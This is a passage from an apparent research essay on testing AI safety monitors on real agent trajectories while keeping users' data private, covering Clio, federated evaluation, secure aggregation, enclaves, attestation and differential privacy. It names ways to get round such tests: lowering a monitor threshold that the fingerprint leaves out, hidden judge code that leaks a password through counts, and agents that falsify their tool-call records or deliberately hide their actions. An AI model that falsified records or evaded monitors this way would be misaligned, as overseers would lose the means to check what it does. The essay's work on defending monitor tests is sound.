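Annamalai and colleagues reply that an outside researcher, or someone the researcher knows, could have that inside information. Anthropic considered a malicious researcher who tries to misuse the study's questions, but not one who also inserts chats. Annamalai and colleagues add that Clio's privacy now depends on how hard it is to insert what could be millions of conversations, and that malicious users reportedly do this routinely. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes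 industrial-scale campaigns to copy its models' abilities, often through networks of fraudulent accounts. The company says new defences have cut the data these campaigns collect by about 90% to 99%, but that doesn't establish how many conversations they could still insert.

Random sampling is probably Anthropic's best protection. If a study includes one in every 100 conversations, an attacker who wants to know about one particular chat will fail 99% of the time because that chat isn't in the sample. A monitor study would have less of this protection, because harm is so rare that testers would want to include most of the traffic, or at least every run the monitor flagged.

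Companies could deal with the problem of inside information by sampling conversations from before they first contacted the researchers, who would then have no chance to insert anything. Anthropic began working with the three teams in February and sampled chats from April and May, so the teams knew about the project before users wrote those chats.

In *Research highlight*, a privacy consultant who writes as Ted criticised Anthropic for calling Clio private without defining what kind of attacker it could withstand. He accepted that Clio might not need a formal guarantee in practice, partly because he understood that Anthropic wasn't sharing the data publicly. Since August, anyone has been able to download the groups from the pilot.

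### Finding failures that nobody had listed

The original Clio paper offers the most useful precedent for testing monitors. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on a sample of 500,000 conversations to look for weaknesses in Anthropic's safety classifiers, a simple kind of monitor that flags harmful chats. A Claude model rated how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5. For each group of conversations, the team then compared the average rating with the share that the classifiers had flagged.

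The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 across groups, but the groups where they disagreed were more informative. The classifiers had wrongly flagged people asking for help with job applications. They had also flagged players discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures, an error that a tester listing likely errors from scratch would probably not have thought of. They had often missed translations of sexually explicit text, which Anthropic's rules prohibit.

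Anthropic's staff can investigate further than outsiders. When they use Clio for safety work, they turn off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised employees can trace a suspicious group back to individual accounts. They found a network of automated accounts producing search engine spam this way, although no single conversation in the group had broken the rules.

The system can also process agents' records. Anthropic used it in October 2024 to look for unexpected harms after releasing a model that could operate a computer. More recently, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions to learn how people use the agent, though this did not test monitors either.

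*ProbeAgent* (2026) grouped 1,244 agent failures from 347 artificial environments in a similar way and produced 536 descriptions of what had gone wrong. For example, some agents planned an action but never carried it out, and others passed a customer to a human and skipped the remaining steps. Each description covered only about two failures on average, so almost all of them would disappear if a company protected privacy by dropping every group with fewer than 50 members.

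Such groups are easier to turn into monitor tests when the same safeguard would prevent every failure in a group. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) instructs a model to treat failures as the same kind only if one specific safeguard would catch them all. By that rule, Ines's agent failed in two ways. A check on borrowed passwords would have caught the login, but it would not catch an agent that deletes bookings through an account it is allowed to use. A tester who found both kinds of failure in the summaries could write synthetic attacks for each and see which ones the monitor flags.

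The question should also allow for the possibility that nothing went wrong. If researchers ask "What did the agent do wrong?", the model will find a fault in every run. In its appendix, Anthropic recommends adding an answer such as "nothing notable", and warns that Clio's descriptions tend to exaggerate. For example, a correct answer given without hedging might be described as "overconfidence". Exaggeration does little harm when testers are looking for ideas, since they can discard the bad ones, but it does much more harm when they count how often faults occur.

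### Why summaries cannot give recall

To calculate recall, testers need to know whether the monitor flagged each harmful run, which group totals don't show. Suppose 300 of a group's 1,000 runs were harmful and the monitor flagged 300 runs. Its recall is 100% if those were the harmful runs and zero if they were all harmless, but the published figures would be the same in both cases.

A researcher could try to get around this by asking whether each run was harmful and whether the monitor flagged it, then requesting a count for each combination of answers. These counts would give an estimate of recall, but this would be the AI judge method described earlier, without people to check the judge's labels. As before, a few harmless runs mislabelled as harmful could make recall look far too low. The minimum group size might also hide some of the counts.

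There is also little evidence on how often the model makes such mistakes. The original paper's accuracy tests covered the topics of conversations. Anthropic says in its appendix that the paper did not validate questions about a model's behaviour. It also advises against using groups to measure how common a harm is, and recommends questions with fixed answers instead.

In October, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reported that about 0.002% of conversations contained requests that broke the company's election rules. That would be about five conversations in the sample of 250,000. The figure is good evidence that such requests are uncommon, but if the model missed another five, the true rate would be twice as high.

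Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and cannot prove that something never happens. An agent that deliberately hides its actions could be rare and hard to recognise from a summary.

Testers can still use summaries to decide which trajectories people should read. Suppose Clio finds a group of 400 runs in which agents used passwords they had come across. Vetted reviewers could read those runs inside a trusted research environment, without knowing which ones the monitor had flagged. If they judged 250 to be misuse and the monitor had flagged 150 of those, its recall for misuse in that group would be 60%. Its recall for all password misuse could be lower, because the group would not include runs whose summaries left out the login, as Ines's might.

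## Sending the monitor to the data with federated evaluation and secure enclaves

Clio and most trusted research environments would show testers one company's traffic at a time. But a monitor that works well on one company's coding agents may do badly on another's email agents. Testers can't pool the companies' trajectories to compare the two, since no AI company is likely to put its customers' mail where a competitor might reach it. Federated evaluation instead sends the monitor to each company, which runs the same test on its own machines and sends back only counts.

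### One monitor at three companies

Suppose a university wants to test one monitor on the agents of three companies. It could proceed as follows:

1. The university and the companies choose one version of the monitor, including its model, prompt and threshold, and calculate a fingerprint of the whole package. Each company can then check that it has the same monitor as the others.
2. They write labelling rules that settle the hard cases, such as whether it counts as harm if an agent uses a colleague's login and nothing breaks.
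3. Labellers at all three companies practise on the same 200 public or invented trajectories. If they disagree too often, the group rewrites the rules and tries again with new ones.
4. Each company lists all its agent runs from the same month and draws a sample by the same method.
5. Each company runs the monitor on its own machines. Its labellers judge the runs without knowing which ones the monitor flagged.
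6. Each company returns the numbers of harmful runs that the monitor caught, harmful runs that it missed, and harmless runs that it flagged. It also reports how many runs its labellers could not judge and how many it left out, with reasons.
7. The university adds up the numbers, if possible without seeing any single company's, and publishes the totals together with how much the companies differed.

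The companies should promise before the monitor runs that they will return their numbers, however bad they look.

Companies have to scale up their sample counts before anyone adds them together. A company that finds four missed cases in a tenth of its unflagged runs should report an estimate of 40 missed cases.

The result applies to the university's monitor, which may be quite different from the companies' own. But labelling is the expensive part of such a test, and each company can run its own monitor on the same labelled runs for little more than the computing cost.

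### Pooled recall and average recall

Imagine that the three companies find all their harmful runs and get these results:

| Company | What its agents mostly do | Harmful runs | Caught by the monitor | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Write software | 400 | 360 | 90% |
| B | Office work | 80 | 48 | 60% |
| C | Handle email and bookings for small firms | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| All three | | 500 | 414 | 83% |

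The monitor caught 414 of the 500 harmful runs, so pooled recall is 83%. The average of the three companies' recall figures, which gives each company equal weight, is only 60%.

Pooled recall is the share of all the harmful runs at these companies that the monitor catches, which a regulator might want to know. It weights each company by its number of harmful runs, so company A counts 20 times as much as company C. The average weights the companies equally and shows how well the monitor does at a typical one. For a fourth company considering the monitor, the average would be a better guide than pooled recall, though still not a good one. If that company's agents handle email for small firms, as Ines's does, it should expect recall closer to 30%.

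The average is also less certain than pooled recall, with a 95% range of about 8 percentage points either way, compared with 3. Company C had only 20 harmful runs, so its true recall could be from about 12% to 54%, but its figure counts as much toward the average as company A's. A study should publish both figures and the spread across companies, because readers couldn't tell from the pooled 83% or the average 60% that the monitor misses most of the harmful runs at one of the three companies.

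Forgetting to scale up the samples would inflate pooled recall. If company A labelled a tenth of its unflagged runs and reported 4 misses when it had 40, pooled recall would appear to be 414 out of 464, or 89%.

### Adding the counts without seeing them

Company C may not want its competitors to know about the 30%. Secure aggregation adds up numbers from several parties while keeping each number secret. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) describes a version for training AI models on data held by many users, and the same arithmetic works for companies.

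Each pair of companies agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its count and the other subtracts. They use only the last three digits of each result, so that it gives no clue to the original size. For the harmful runs caught, this might look as follows:

| Company | True count | Secret numbers | What it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 360 | +517 (shared with B), +284 (shared with C) | 161 |
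| B | 48 | −517 (shared with A), +901 (shared with C) | 432 |
| C | 6 | −284 (shared with A), −901 (shared with B) | 821 |

The three numbers sent add up to 1,414. The secret numbers cancel out, so the last three digits, 414, are the correct total. The university can't learn Company C's true count from the 821 it sent, because a different pair of secret numbers could have turned any count into 821.

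If company B dropped out halfway, its secret numbers would no longer cancel and the total would be useless. The method in the 2016 paper fixes this by letting the remaining participants reconstruct the missing secrets. The version in *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019) still works if up to a third of participants drop out. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) notes that some of the computation grows with the square of the number of participants, which limits a group to hundreds, enough for a study of AI companies.

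Publishing the spread is harder. The companies could use secure aggregation to add up their recall figures and the squares of those figures, from which the university can calculate the average (60%) and the standard deviation (about 24 percentage points). But with only three companies, each could use these results to work out the other two recall figures. Company A knows its own recall is 90%, so the other two must add up to 90%, and the sum of the squares shows that they are 60% and 30%, though not which competitor had which.

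The university could instead publish how many companies fall into each broad band of recall, such as below 50%. More participants would also help. There are few large AI companies, but banks and hospitals that keep logs of their own agents could also take part, and a total from 30 of them would reveal very little about any one of them.

### MedPerf and the childhood cancer pilot

Medical researchers already test AI models this way. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a platform created by MLCommons, an association of companies and academics. A committee defines the test and approves the models. Each hospital downloads three software packages. The first puts the hospital's data into a standard format and checks it, the second runs the model, and the third compares the model's answers with the hospital's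 labels. The hospital looks at the scores and decides whether to upload them.

The largest test so far was the FeTS challenge, in which researchers submitted models that outline brain tumours on scans. It tested 41 models at 32 sites on six continents. In *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025) found that the models did well on average but worse at some hospitals, and concluded that they might need adapting to each hospital before wide use. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, reports that one model scored 95% at one institution and 63% at another. Agents' work probably varies at least as much between companies as brain scans do between hospitals.

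MedPerf's approval rule would be risky in a monitor test. A hospital has little to lose if someone else's model does badly on its patients, but company C, whose agents caused 20 harmful runs of which the monitor caught six, has an obvious reason not to upload its result. If it withheld that result, average recall would rise from 60% to 75%, and outsiders would not know why.

Hospitals also complained that MedPerf's error messages were too sparse to show what had gone wrong. Karargyris and colleagues were working on this, but the problem would be harder to fix with agents, because a detailed error message might contain someone's email.

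The UK-US cancer data pilot also hid each site's totals. *Using Privacy Enhancing Technologies to Enable International Data Sharing* (2025), a post on the British Government Digital Service (GDS) blog, describes how England's cancer registry and the US National Cancer Institute set out to study very rare childhood tumours, some of which affect fewer than two children per million each year. Neither country has enough cases to study alone, and exporting patients' records is slow and sometimes impossible.

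An analyst might ask how many children with a certain tumour survived for five years. The same approved query runs inside both institutions' systems. Each returns an encrypted total, and a program in a secure enclave decrypts and sums them. It then adds a little random noise and hides any result below five. The enclave prevents each institution from seeing the other's exact national figure, but with only two participants, either can estimate it by subtracting its own count from the published total. Most of the protection for individual children comes from the noise and hiding small results.

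The clearest benefit was faster approval. The English registry obtained its approvals in about two months, while international projects usually take over a year. GDS credits the technology and the decision to publish the exact privacy settings, which let approvers discuss the risk in concrete terms. When the post appeared in October 2025, researchers had not yet produced statistics from real patients.

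Both projects benefited because doctors largely agree on what a tumour is, whereas companies testing a monitor may not agree on what counts as harm by an agent.

### Companies that count differently

Company B might count a borrowed password as harmful only if the agent then damages something. Under the agreed rules, it had 80 harmful runs and the monitor caught 48. Under its own rule, it has 40, and the monitor caught 36 of them because damage is easy to spot. The monitor's recall rises from 60% to 90%, though the monitor hasn't changed. Practising on shared trajectories should reveal such a difference before the study. To catch later drift in labelling, the university can give every company the same invented runs to mix into its labellers' work, then compare the labels.

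Companies can also select different data. One might skip runs of more than 500 steps because they are expensive to process, and another might leave out business customers. Long runs give an agent more chances to do harm, and business accounts may involve the most sensitive systems, so either choice could make the monitor look better. The counts of excluded runs will at least show that a company left some out.

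Some companies might lie about their results. A small company's lie can mainly distort the average, while a large company's can mainly distort pooled recall. If company C, which is small, falsely claimed that the monitor had caught all 20 of its harmful runs, the average would rise from 60% to 83%, but pooled recall would rise only from 83% to 86%. If company A, which is large, falsely claimed a perfect score, pooled recall would rise to 91%, but the average would rise only to 63%.

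Secure aggregation makes it easier for companies to submit false counts. The 2016 protocol assumes that everyone follows the rules, and *CQSA* (2026) notes that hiding individual contributions also makes it harder for the organiser to detect dishonest ones. The companies could agree in advance that, after they report, the university will visit one of them at random and have vetted reviewers relabel a few hundred of its runs. Expecting such a visit one year in three would give a company good reason to count honestly.

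Even honest counts will miss harm that is split between companies. Say the clinic has a booking agent from company B, and Ines's agent, from company A, asks it to clear forty bookings. Company A's labellers see a polite request to a business partner, and company B's see an agent helping a supplier. Both label the run harmless, so the total count of harmful runs is zero. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* argues that no single organisation can evaluate such a combined system, and proposes that the organisations evaluate it jointly. Somebody would then have to put the two trajectories side by side, which federated counting is designed to avoid.

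A small company's numbers can also expose its customers. If company C serves only two hospitals and the study breaks its results down by industry, a single harmful run under "hospitals" points to one of those two. Comparing two studies carries the same risk as comparing OpenSAFELY's tables. If company C takes part in only one study, and the other companies' figures barely change, the difference between the totals is roughly company C's count. The combined numbers therefore need their own protection, such as differential privacy.

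### How enclaves and attestation work

Sending a monitor to several companies is risky for whoever built it, because each company gets a copy of the model and could study its weaknesses and train its agents to get past it. The university has to trust that each company ran the monitor it received. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that a secure enclave is meant to solve both problems.

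The chip maker burns secret numbers into each processor. Every time an enclave starts, the processor creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt the enclave's memory. It destroys the key when the enclave stops. The people who run the machine can copy the memory but should see only encrypted data.

The secret numbers also let the processor sign an attestation report, which contains a fingerprint of all the software in the enclave. Before the university sends its monitor to company A's enclave, it would:

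1. build the enclave's software from public source code and calculate the fingerprint it ought to have;
2. send the enclave a new random number, which has to appear in the report, so that company A cannot pass off an old report as a current one;
3. check the signature against a certificate from the chip maker, to make sure that the report comes from a genuine chip;
4. compare the two fingerprints, and send the monitor only if they match.

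The report also contains a public key that the enclave created when it started. The university encrypts the monitor with this key, so only that enclave can decrypt it. Company A follows the same steps before it sends any trajectories.

Both sides still have to trust somebody, because the lowest layers of a processor's software are closed and only the chip maker knows exactly what they do. Trask and colleagues say the guarantee would fail only if the chip maker and the company running the machine worked together. That assumes the chip and software have no flaws, which is not always true.

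An enclave also doesn't protect anyone from the program running inside it. If the approved program emails every trajectory to the university, attestation will still pass, because it only checks that the approved program is the one running. Each side therefore has to read the other's code or find another way to limit what that code can do.

### The double-blind test of Gemini

In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced that outsiders had used an enclave to test one of its models without either side seeing the other's secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares the problem to an exam. If a developer sees the questions in advance, its model may train on them, and then the score means little. But developers don't want to hand their models to the examiners.

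AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with reserved questions that had never been shown to a model. The questions came from AILuminate, an MLCommons benchmark that covers subjects such as cyberattacks, self-harm and chemical weapons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own secret prompts on harmful content in a Singaporean setting.

PySyft, a program from the nonprofit OpenMined, managed the exchange. Google and the evaluators each uploaded their material and code to an enclave on Google's cloud and checked the attestation report. PySyft ran the code only after both had approved it. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the replies.

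Google did not want to show all its code, and evaluators may want to hide some of theirs. As a partial solution, PySyft's makers let a party black out parts of its code if the enclave can confirm that those parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. This did not fully work for Gemini, because Google's software contains proprietary functions that would have taken too much engineering to replace. AVERI knowingly accepted that nobody outside Google could inspect this code.

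Trask and colleagues list two other weaknesses. Outsiders could not rebuild every part of the operating system to check that the fingerprint matched, because building it requires Google's private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation report. Google owned the model and ran the data centre too, so AVERI was relying on Google for much of the evidence that Google could not see AVERI's prompts. I think the evidence still has some value, since a secret breach would have required deliberate effort, but a neutral cloud company and an independent checker would have made it much stronger.

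The technical report gives no test scores or price. It puts the slowdown from the enclave at under 5%, citing a 2023 NVIDIA article. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, give 5% to 7% for ordinary use, though they work for Tinfoil, which sells enclave hosting. They also report a slowdown of 33% to 38% in a test where the think tank Pour Demain attached a tool for looking inside a model with about 744 billion parameters. The tool made the processor and the graphics chips exchange many more messages, each of which the enclave had to encrypt.

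In the earlier example, one pass of the monitor over a million trajectories cost $50,000. An enclave would add about $3,000 for a monitor that reads only text, and perhaps $18,000 for one that also reads a model's internal activity.

The human work takes longer than the computation. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe a 2024 trial by Anthropic, the British AI Safety Institute and OpenMined that involved no secret material, only GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. With everyone on one call, agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, and people spent all but 71 seconds of that preparing, reviewing and approving. The report on the Gemini test also identifies legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck.

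The American government is also interested, and in March 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed a research agreement with OpenMined. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says CAISI and OpenMined will use PySyft to study how to evaluate AI systems when the data, the models or the tests have to stay confidential. The announcement does not mention monitors, but it does mention the difficulty of getting real-world data, so this work may come closer to user traffic than the Gemini test did.

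### Replacing the test prompts with user trajectories

The Gemini test protected the evaluators' prompts and Google's model weights. It involved no user data. A monitor test would use the same kind of enclave for a different exchange:

| | Gemini test | Monitor test on user trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| What the company brings | Model weights | Trajectories, and perhaps its own monitor |
| What the evaluators bring | Secret prompts | A monitor, or an AI judge to check the company's |
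| Whose secrets are at risk | Two organisations that agreed to the test | Also Ines, Tom, the nurse and everyone else in the records |
| Who reads the outputs | AVERI's staff, in AVERI's test | Nobody outside the enclave, except for approved counts |
| Size | A small model on one graphics processor | Perhaps 50 billion tokens a month |

The biggest change is in how outputs are handled. AVERI's staff decrypted Gemini's replies and judged them by hand, which was harmless because AVERI's prompts contained nothing private. A monitor's explanations may quote private mail, so only numbers should leave the enclave, and people can't do the labelling from numbers alone.

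One way around this is to have an AI judge read every run inside the enclave and pick out the ones people need to see, which was about 1,600 of a million in the earlier plan. The company would then open those runs in a trusted research environment, where vetted reviewers could label them, and send the labels back into the enclave for the final count. People would read only those runs, and no outside organisation would receive any of the others. The judge could still miss the same runs as the monitor.

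An enclave that returns only numbers can still leak private data. Suppose the evaluators keep their judge's code hidden and the enclave returns four counts, each up to a million. Together, the counts can encode about 80 bits, enough for a ten-character password. A dishonest evaluator could write a judge that finds a password and encodes it in the counts. A list of approved functions would not prevent this, because the judge is allowed to return counts. The company could insist on reading the code, or have the enclave round the counts and reject implausible ones.

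MedPerf is the closest precedent for testing on real personal data. Mitchell reports that it now runs in enclaves on Google's cloud, where researchers are testing brain tumour models on private scans from several countries. Neither the hospitals, the other participants nor Google can see the scans or the model's code during the test. However, the hospitals have already labelled these scans, and the scans don't contain passwords, as an agent's user data might.

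The size of the monitor may be a temporary obstacle. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran on a single graphics processor, while a monitor built on a very large model would need a cluster of them. Trask and colleagues name clusters as their next step. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that clusters could leak information in new ways, such as through the timing of messages between processors.

### How someone could break into an enclave

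In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. From this they recovered the processors' attestation keys on Intel machines, and signing keys belonging to software running inside the enclave on AMD machines. Someone with an Intel attestation key can forge a report that makes an ordinary machine look like an enclave, and then read whatever people send to it.

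The attack requires physical access to the machine. Chip makers generally treat such attacks as outside what their enclaves protect against, which is reasonable if the worry is a hacker on the internet. But if the university's monitor ran in the data centre of company A, the company being tested, company A would have the physical access it needed to steal the monitor or forge the results. A data centre that belongs to neither side would be safer, but the trajectories would then have to leave company A.

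Mistakes in the setup are probably a more common danger. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems in a system that uses enclaves to run AI on private messages. Eight were serious and could have let an attacker get around the privacy protections. In one case, the system loaded some settings after taking the fingerprint of its software. An insider at Meta, which owns WhatsApp, could have changed those settings to load malicious code, and the fingerprint would still have looked correct.

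The same mistake could ruin a monitor test without exposing anyone's data. If the monitor's threshold were in a settings file outside the fingerprint, a company could lower the threshold for the day of the test. The monitor would flag far more runs and its recall would rise, but the attestation report would stay the same. The fingerprint should cover the threshold, the prompt, the model weights and anything else that affects what the monitor flags.

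CENSUS's *Challenging the boundaries of confidential computing for AI* is more encouraging about the type of hardware used for Gemini. The security company found that the hardware's basic isolation and attestation worked as intended, but that some weaknesses still needed attention. NCC Group (2025) needed ten consultants and 100 person-days to review a whole system, Google's Private AI Compute, which runs AI on users' private data in the cloud. A university could not do that for each of three companies, so it would have to rely on published reviews and use a system that several studies share.

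### Correct results from incomplete data

Suppose the chip is genuine, nobody has tampered with the building, and the enclave returns a signed result in which the monitor caught 80 harmful runs and missed 20. The university then knows which program produced those numbers, but not whether company A submitted all its trajectories.

Company A could have removed 10,000 runs from a product with a known problem before loading the rest. The program and its fingerprint would be the same, so the signature would still be valid. Attestation covers the software in the enclave, so it wouldn't reveal that Company A had removed data beforehand.

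The program in the enclave can help a little by calculating a fingerprint of each trajectory it receives and including the fingerprints in the signed result. If company A had to hand over a list of fingerprints before the study, as in the plan for a trusted research environment, the university could check that every listed run entered the enclave unaltered. The university would still have to trust the list, which the company also wrote.

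A better but more expensive solution would be to make the list while the agents work. The service that runs company A's agents could use attested software that adds a fingerprint of each run to a log as soon as the run ends, and an outside organisation could keep a copy. Company A could then no longer drop a run months later because it looked bad. Company A could still run some agents through another service that keeps no such log, so testers would have to compare the log's totals with billing records or check the log for test runs they had submitted themselves.

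The records may also be false before anyone fingerprints them. During the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, agents learned to falsify the record of their tool calls. An enclave would have processed the falsified transcripts as given and signed the result.

### The legal position of each site

Keeping the trajectories at each company solves only some of the legal problems. A company that runs a monitor on its own machines and returns four totals discloses no content, so the US Stored Communications Act should rarely prevent this. But the company still has to keep its privacy promises, and a contract that forbids using a customer's data for anything except providing the service would also forbid a local test.

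European law offers less relief, because the GDPR covers any use of personal data, including use by an organisation that already has it. The requirements described earlier for purpose, legal basis, sensitive data and business customers' trajectories still apply. But a company no longer has to justify giving the content to an outsider. If the totals are truly anonymous, it can also send them abroad without following the rules on exporting personal data.

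The university might have legal duties even if it never sees a trajectory. In a 2018 case, the Court of Justice of the EU held that the operator of a Facebook page shared responsibility for processing visitors' data, although Facebook gave it only anonymous statistics. The operator had helped to set the criteria for those statistics. A university that decides which runs to sample and how to label them arguably does more than that. It should sign an agreement with each company on who informs users, who answers complaints and who deletes which data.

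If the enclave is in somebody else's data centre, the trajectories leave the company, which changes the legal position. Encrypting personal data protects it but does not by itself exempt it from the GDPR. The company would need a contract with whoever runs the data centre, and would have to follow the GDPR's export rules if the machine was outside the EU. American courts do not seem to have decided whether putting a message where no person can read it counts as disclosing it, so a cautious company would ask for its customers' consent.

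A business that tests its own agents is in the simplest position. A bank, for example, usually controls the logs of the agents its staff use, so it can run the university's monitor on them without asking its AI supplier to reuse a customer's data. It still needs a legal basis for the testing and must explain it to its staff and customers.

Organisations can share much of the legal work by using a standard agreement. Karargyris and colleagues say hospitals often need several months to negotiate a data-sharing agreement, and that MedPerf aims to replace such agreements with a standard one, since every site uses the same technical safeguards. They add that no technology should fully replace legal duties. AI companies could draw up a similar agreement for monitor tests that bans copying the monitor and requires sites to return every count.

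## Publishing results with differential privacy

Published counts can expose someone even when nobody outside the company reads a trajectory. Suppose a company reports that its monitor caught 80 harmful runs in March. Ines then asks the company to delete her data, and it publishes a corrected count of 79. Anyone who knows about her request can work out that her agent did something harmful.

Rounding both figures to 80 would hide the change, but the protection rounding gives is hard to measure once a company has published dozens of overlapping tables. Differential privacy instead adds random noise to each figure and puts a mathematical limit on how much all the figures together can reveal.

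### What the formula guarantees

America's standards institute, NIST, has published guidelines for judging claims about differential privacy. The December 2023 draft, Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, gives the standard definition, which can be written as

Pr[*M*(*D*₁) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*₂) ∈ *S*].

*D*₁ and *D*₂ are two versions of the data that differ by one person or one record, such as March's trajectories with and without Ines's. *M* is the procedure that produces the published figures, including adding the noise, and *S* is any set of its possible results. The inequality must hold for every *S* and every such pair of datasets, in either order.

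Adding or removing Ines's data can make any published result at most *e*^ε times as likely. This also limits what a snooper can learn. If they start with a 50:50 guess about whether her run was in the data, the last column below shows how sure they could become that it was.

| ε | Most that one record can multiply a result's probability by | Highest certainty from a 50:50 guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% |
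| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 5 | 148 | 99% |

The limit holds whatever else the snooper knows, including the contents of every other trajectory. Removing names does not guarantee this, because how well it protects users depends on what other information people can find.

The usual way to meet the definition for a count is to add a random number from the Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls away equally on both sides. The standard deviation of this noise is √2 × sensitivity / ε, where sensitivity is the most that one person or record could change the count. A single trajectory can change the count of caught harmful runs by at most 1, so at an ε of 1 the standard deviation is about 1.4. The company might publish 81 in its first report and 78 in its second, and readers could not tell whether the difference came from Ines or from the noise.

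Differential privacy does not stop people from using general facts to draw conclusions about Ines. If the study found that agents with access to a mailbox often misuse passwords, her clients might suspect her agent of misusing them, even if her trajectory had never been in the study.

### The people running the test still see everything

The noise protects people from readers of the results, but not from the company, the reviewers who label trajectories, or anyone who breaks into the system that stores the records. Near and Darais call this the central model, in which everyone has to trust whoever holds the original data. A company could truthfully describe a university's published counts as differentially private even if it had given the university a million unprotected trajectories.

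In the alternative, called the local model, each person adds noise before handing over any data. Apple uses this model to estimate which emojis are popular, but it gives useful results only for the most popular ones. It would not work for a monitor test. Even if every user correctly labeled their own runs and reported a randomly altered yes or no for each at an ε of 1, the error on a count from a million runs would be around 960, far more than the 20 that the monitor missed in the earlier example.

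Testers therefore need the central model and some other protection for the trajectories themselves. They could count and add noise inside a trusted research environment or a secure enclave, as the UK-US cancer pilot did, and release only the noisy figures.

### Protecting a message, a trajectory, a user or an organisation

The definition involves two datasets that differ by one unit, and testers have to decide what counts as a unit. Near and Darais consider this choice, the unit of privacy, in many ways more important than ε. In their example of taxi records, protecting each trip separately hides any one trip but may not hide where a frequent passenger lives.

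For agents, there are four main choices:

- **Message.** The published figures reveal little about whether Ines sent one particular message. But a single agent run may contain hundreds of messages and tool results, and her client's name may be in many of them.
- **Trajectory.** This covers everything in one run, including the surgery, the password and the complaint about the nurse. If Ines's agent does similar work for the clinic every evening, the pattern across runs has much less protection.
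- **User.** This covers all of Ines's runs together. It does not cover those of her business partner, Tom, so a competitor might still learn something about their firm.
- **Organisation.** This covers every run from the firm's account, which is what a business customer would probably want. For a bank with thousands of employees, it takes an enormous amount of noise.

None of these units fits the nurse, who has no account. Near and Darais warn that with text such as email, it is often unclear whose data it is. If the nurse appears only in Ines's runs, protecting Ines as a user protects the nurse equally well. If the clinic's manager also uses an agent that reads about the nurse, the nurse appears in two users' data, and an ε of 1 per user guarantees her only an ε of 2, which is weaker protection.

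### OpenAI Signals

OpenAI uses differential privacy for Signals, its public dataset on how people use ChatGPT. For version 1.0, whose data ended in December 2025, OpenAI sampled 100,000 messages from each month. AI classifiers sorted the messages into the categories used in "How People Use ChatGPT".

OpenAI set ε at 2 and chose the message as the unit. It then had to calculate how much one message could change everything it published. There were 24 sets of statistics, such as topics by month and topics by age group. One message could count in at most 21 of them, because some exclude one another: a message cannot come from both India and the United States. OpenAI also weighted messages to correct for changes in its sampling, and no message had a weight above 1.5. The overall sensitivity was therefore

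√(21 × 1.5²) ≈ 6.87.

Adding the 21 possible changes would give 31.5. OpenAI could use the much smaller figure because it added Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, and the amount of Gaussian noise needed depends on the square root of the sum of the squared changes. This makes Gaussian noise a good choice for publishing many statistics at once.

Gaussian noise meets a slightly weaker definition of differential privacy, which adds a second number, δ, to the right-hand side of the inequality. The δ allows for rare results where the limit does not apply. OpenAI set δ to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of messages its users sent in the period.

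Near and Darais advise making δ much smaller than that. They point out that a procedure that publishes all the data of one randomly chosen person out of *n* can meet the weaker definition once δ exceeds 1/*n*. OpenAI's procedure uses Gaussian noise, which does not fail in this way, so I don't think this puts its users in any real danger. But a δ of 1/*N* is a poor choice for a monitor test that uses some other procedure.

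OpenAI could also add less noise because it had sampled the messages. Someone looking for a particular message would not know whether it was in the sample. If *s* is the share of messages sampled, OpenAI could calibrate the noise to a larger value,

ε′ = ln(1 + (*e*^ε − 1)/*s*),

and still meet the original guarantee for all messages. In an imagined month with a billion messages, of which OpenAI sampled 100,000, ε′ would be about 11. The standard deviation of the noise on each count would fall from about 20 messages to about 3.

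That much noise hardly affects a count of 40,000 messages, but it matters for small groups. OpenAI warns that series based on few messages, such as the topics in one American state, are less precise. It also puts rare work activities into a single "other" category.

The guarantee is much weaker for people who send a lot of messages. If a user sends 1,000, the formal limit for the messages combined is an ε of 2,000, which is too large to be meaningful. In practice, sampling still gives such a user considerable protection. If OpenAI samples one message in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 is included. A monitor test that counts every trajectory would not give users this protection.

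OpenAI accurately describes the guarantee in its technical notes: it protects each message, not each person. In a report for a wider audience, OpenAI promises that message content is protected and adds, "We share patterns, not people." Readers could easily take this to mean that the guarantee protects each person.

According to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), the October release covers messages up to September 2026 but still excludes business accounts and the coding agent Codex. Signals is therefore a precedent for publishing figures about private traffic, but it provides little information about agents and none about monitors.

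### How much noise a recall figure can take

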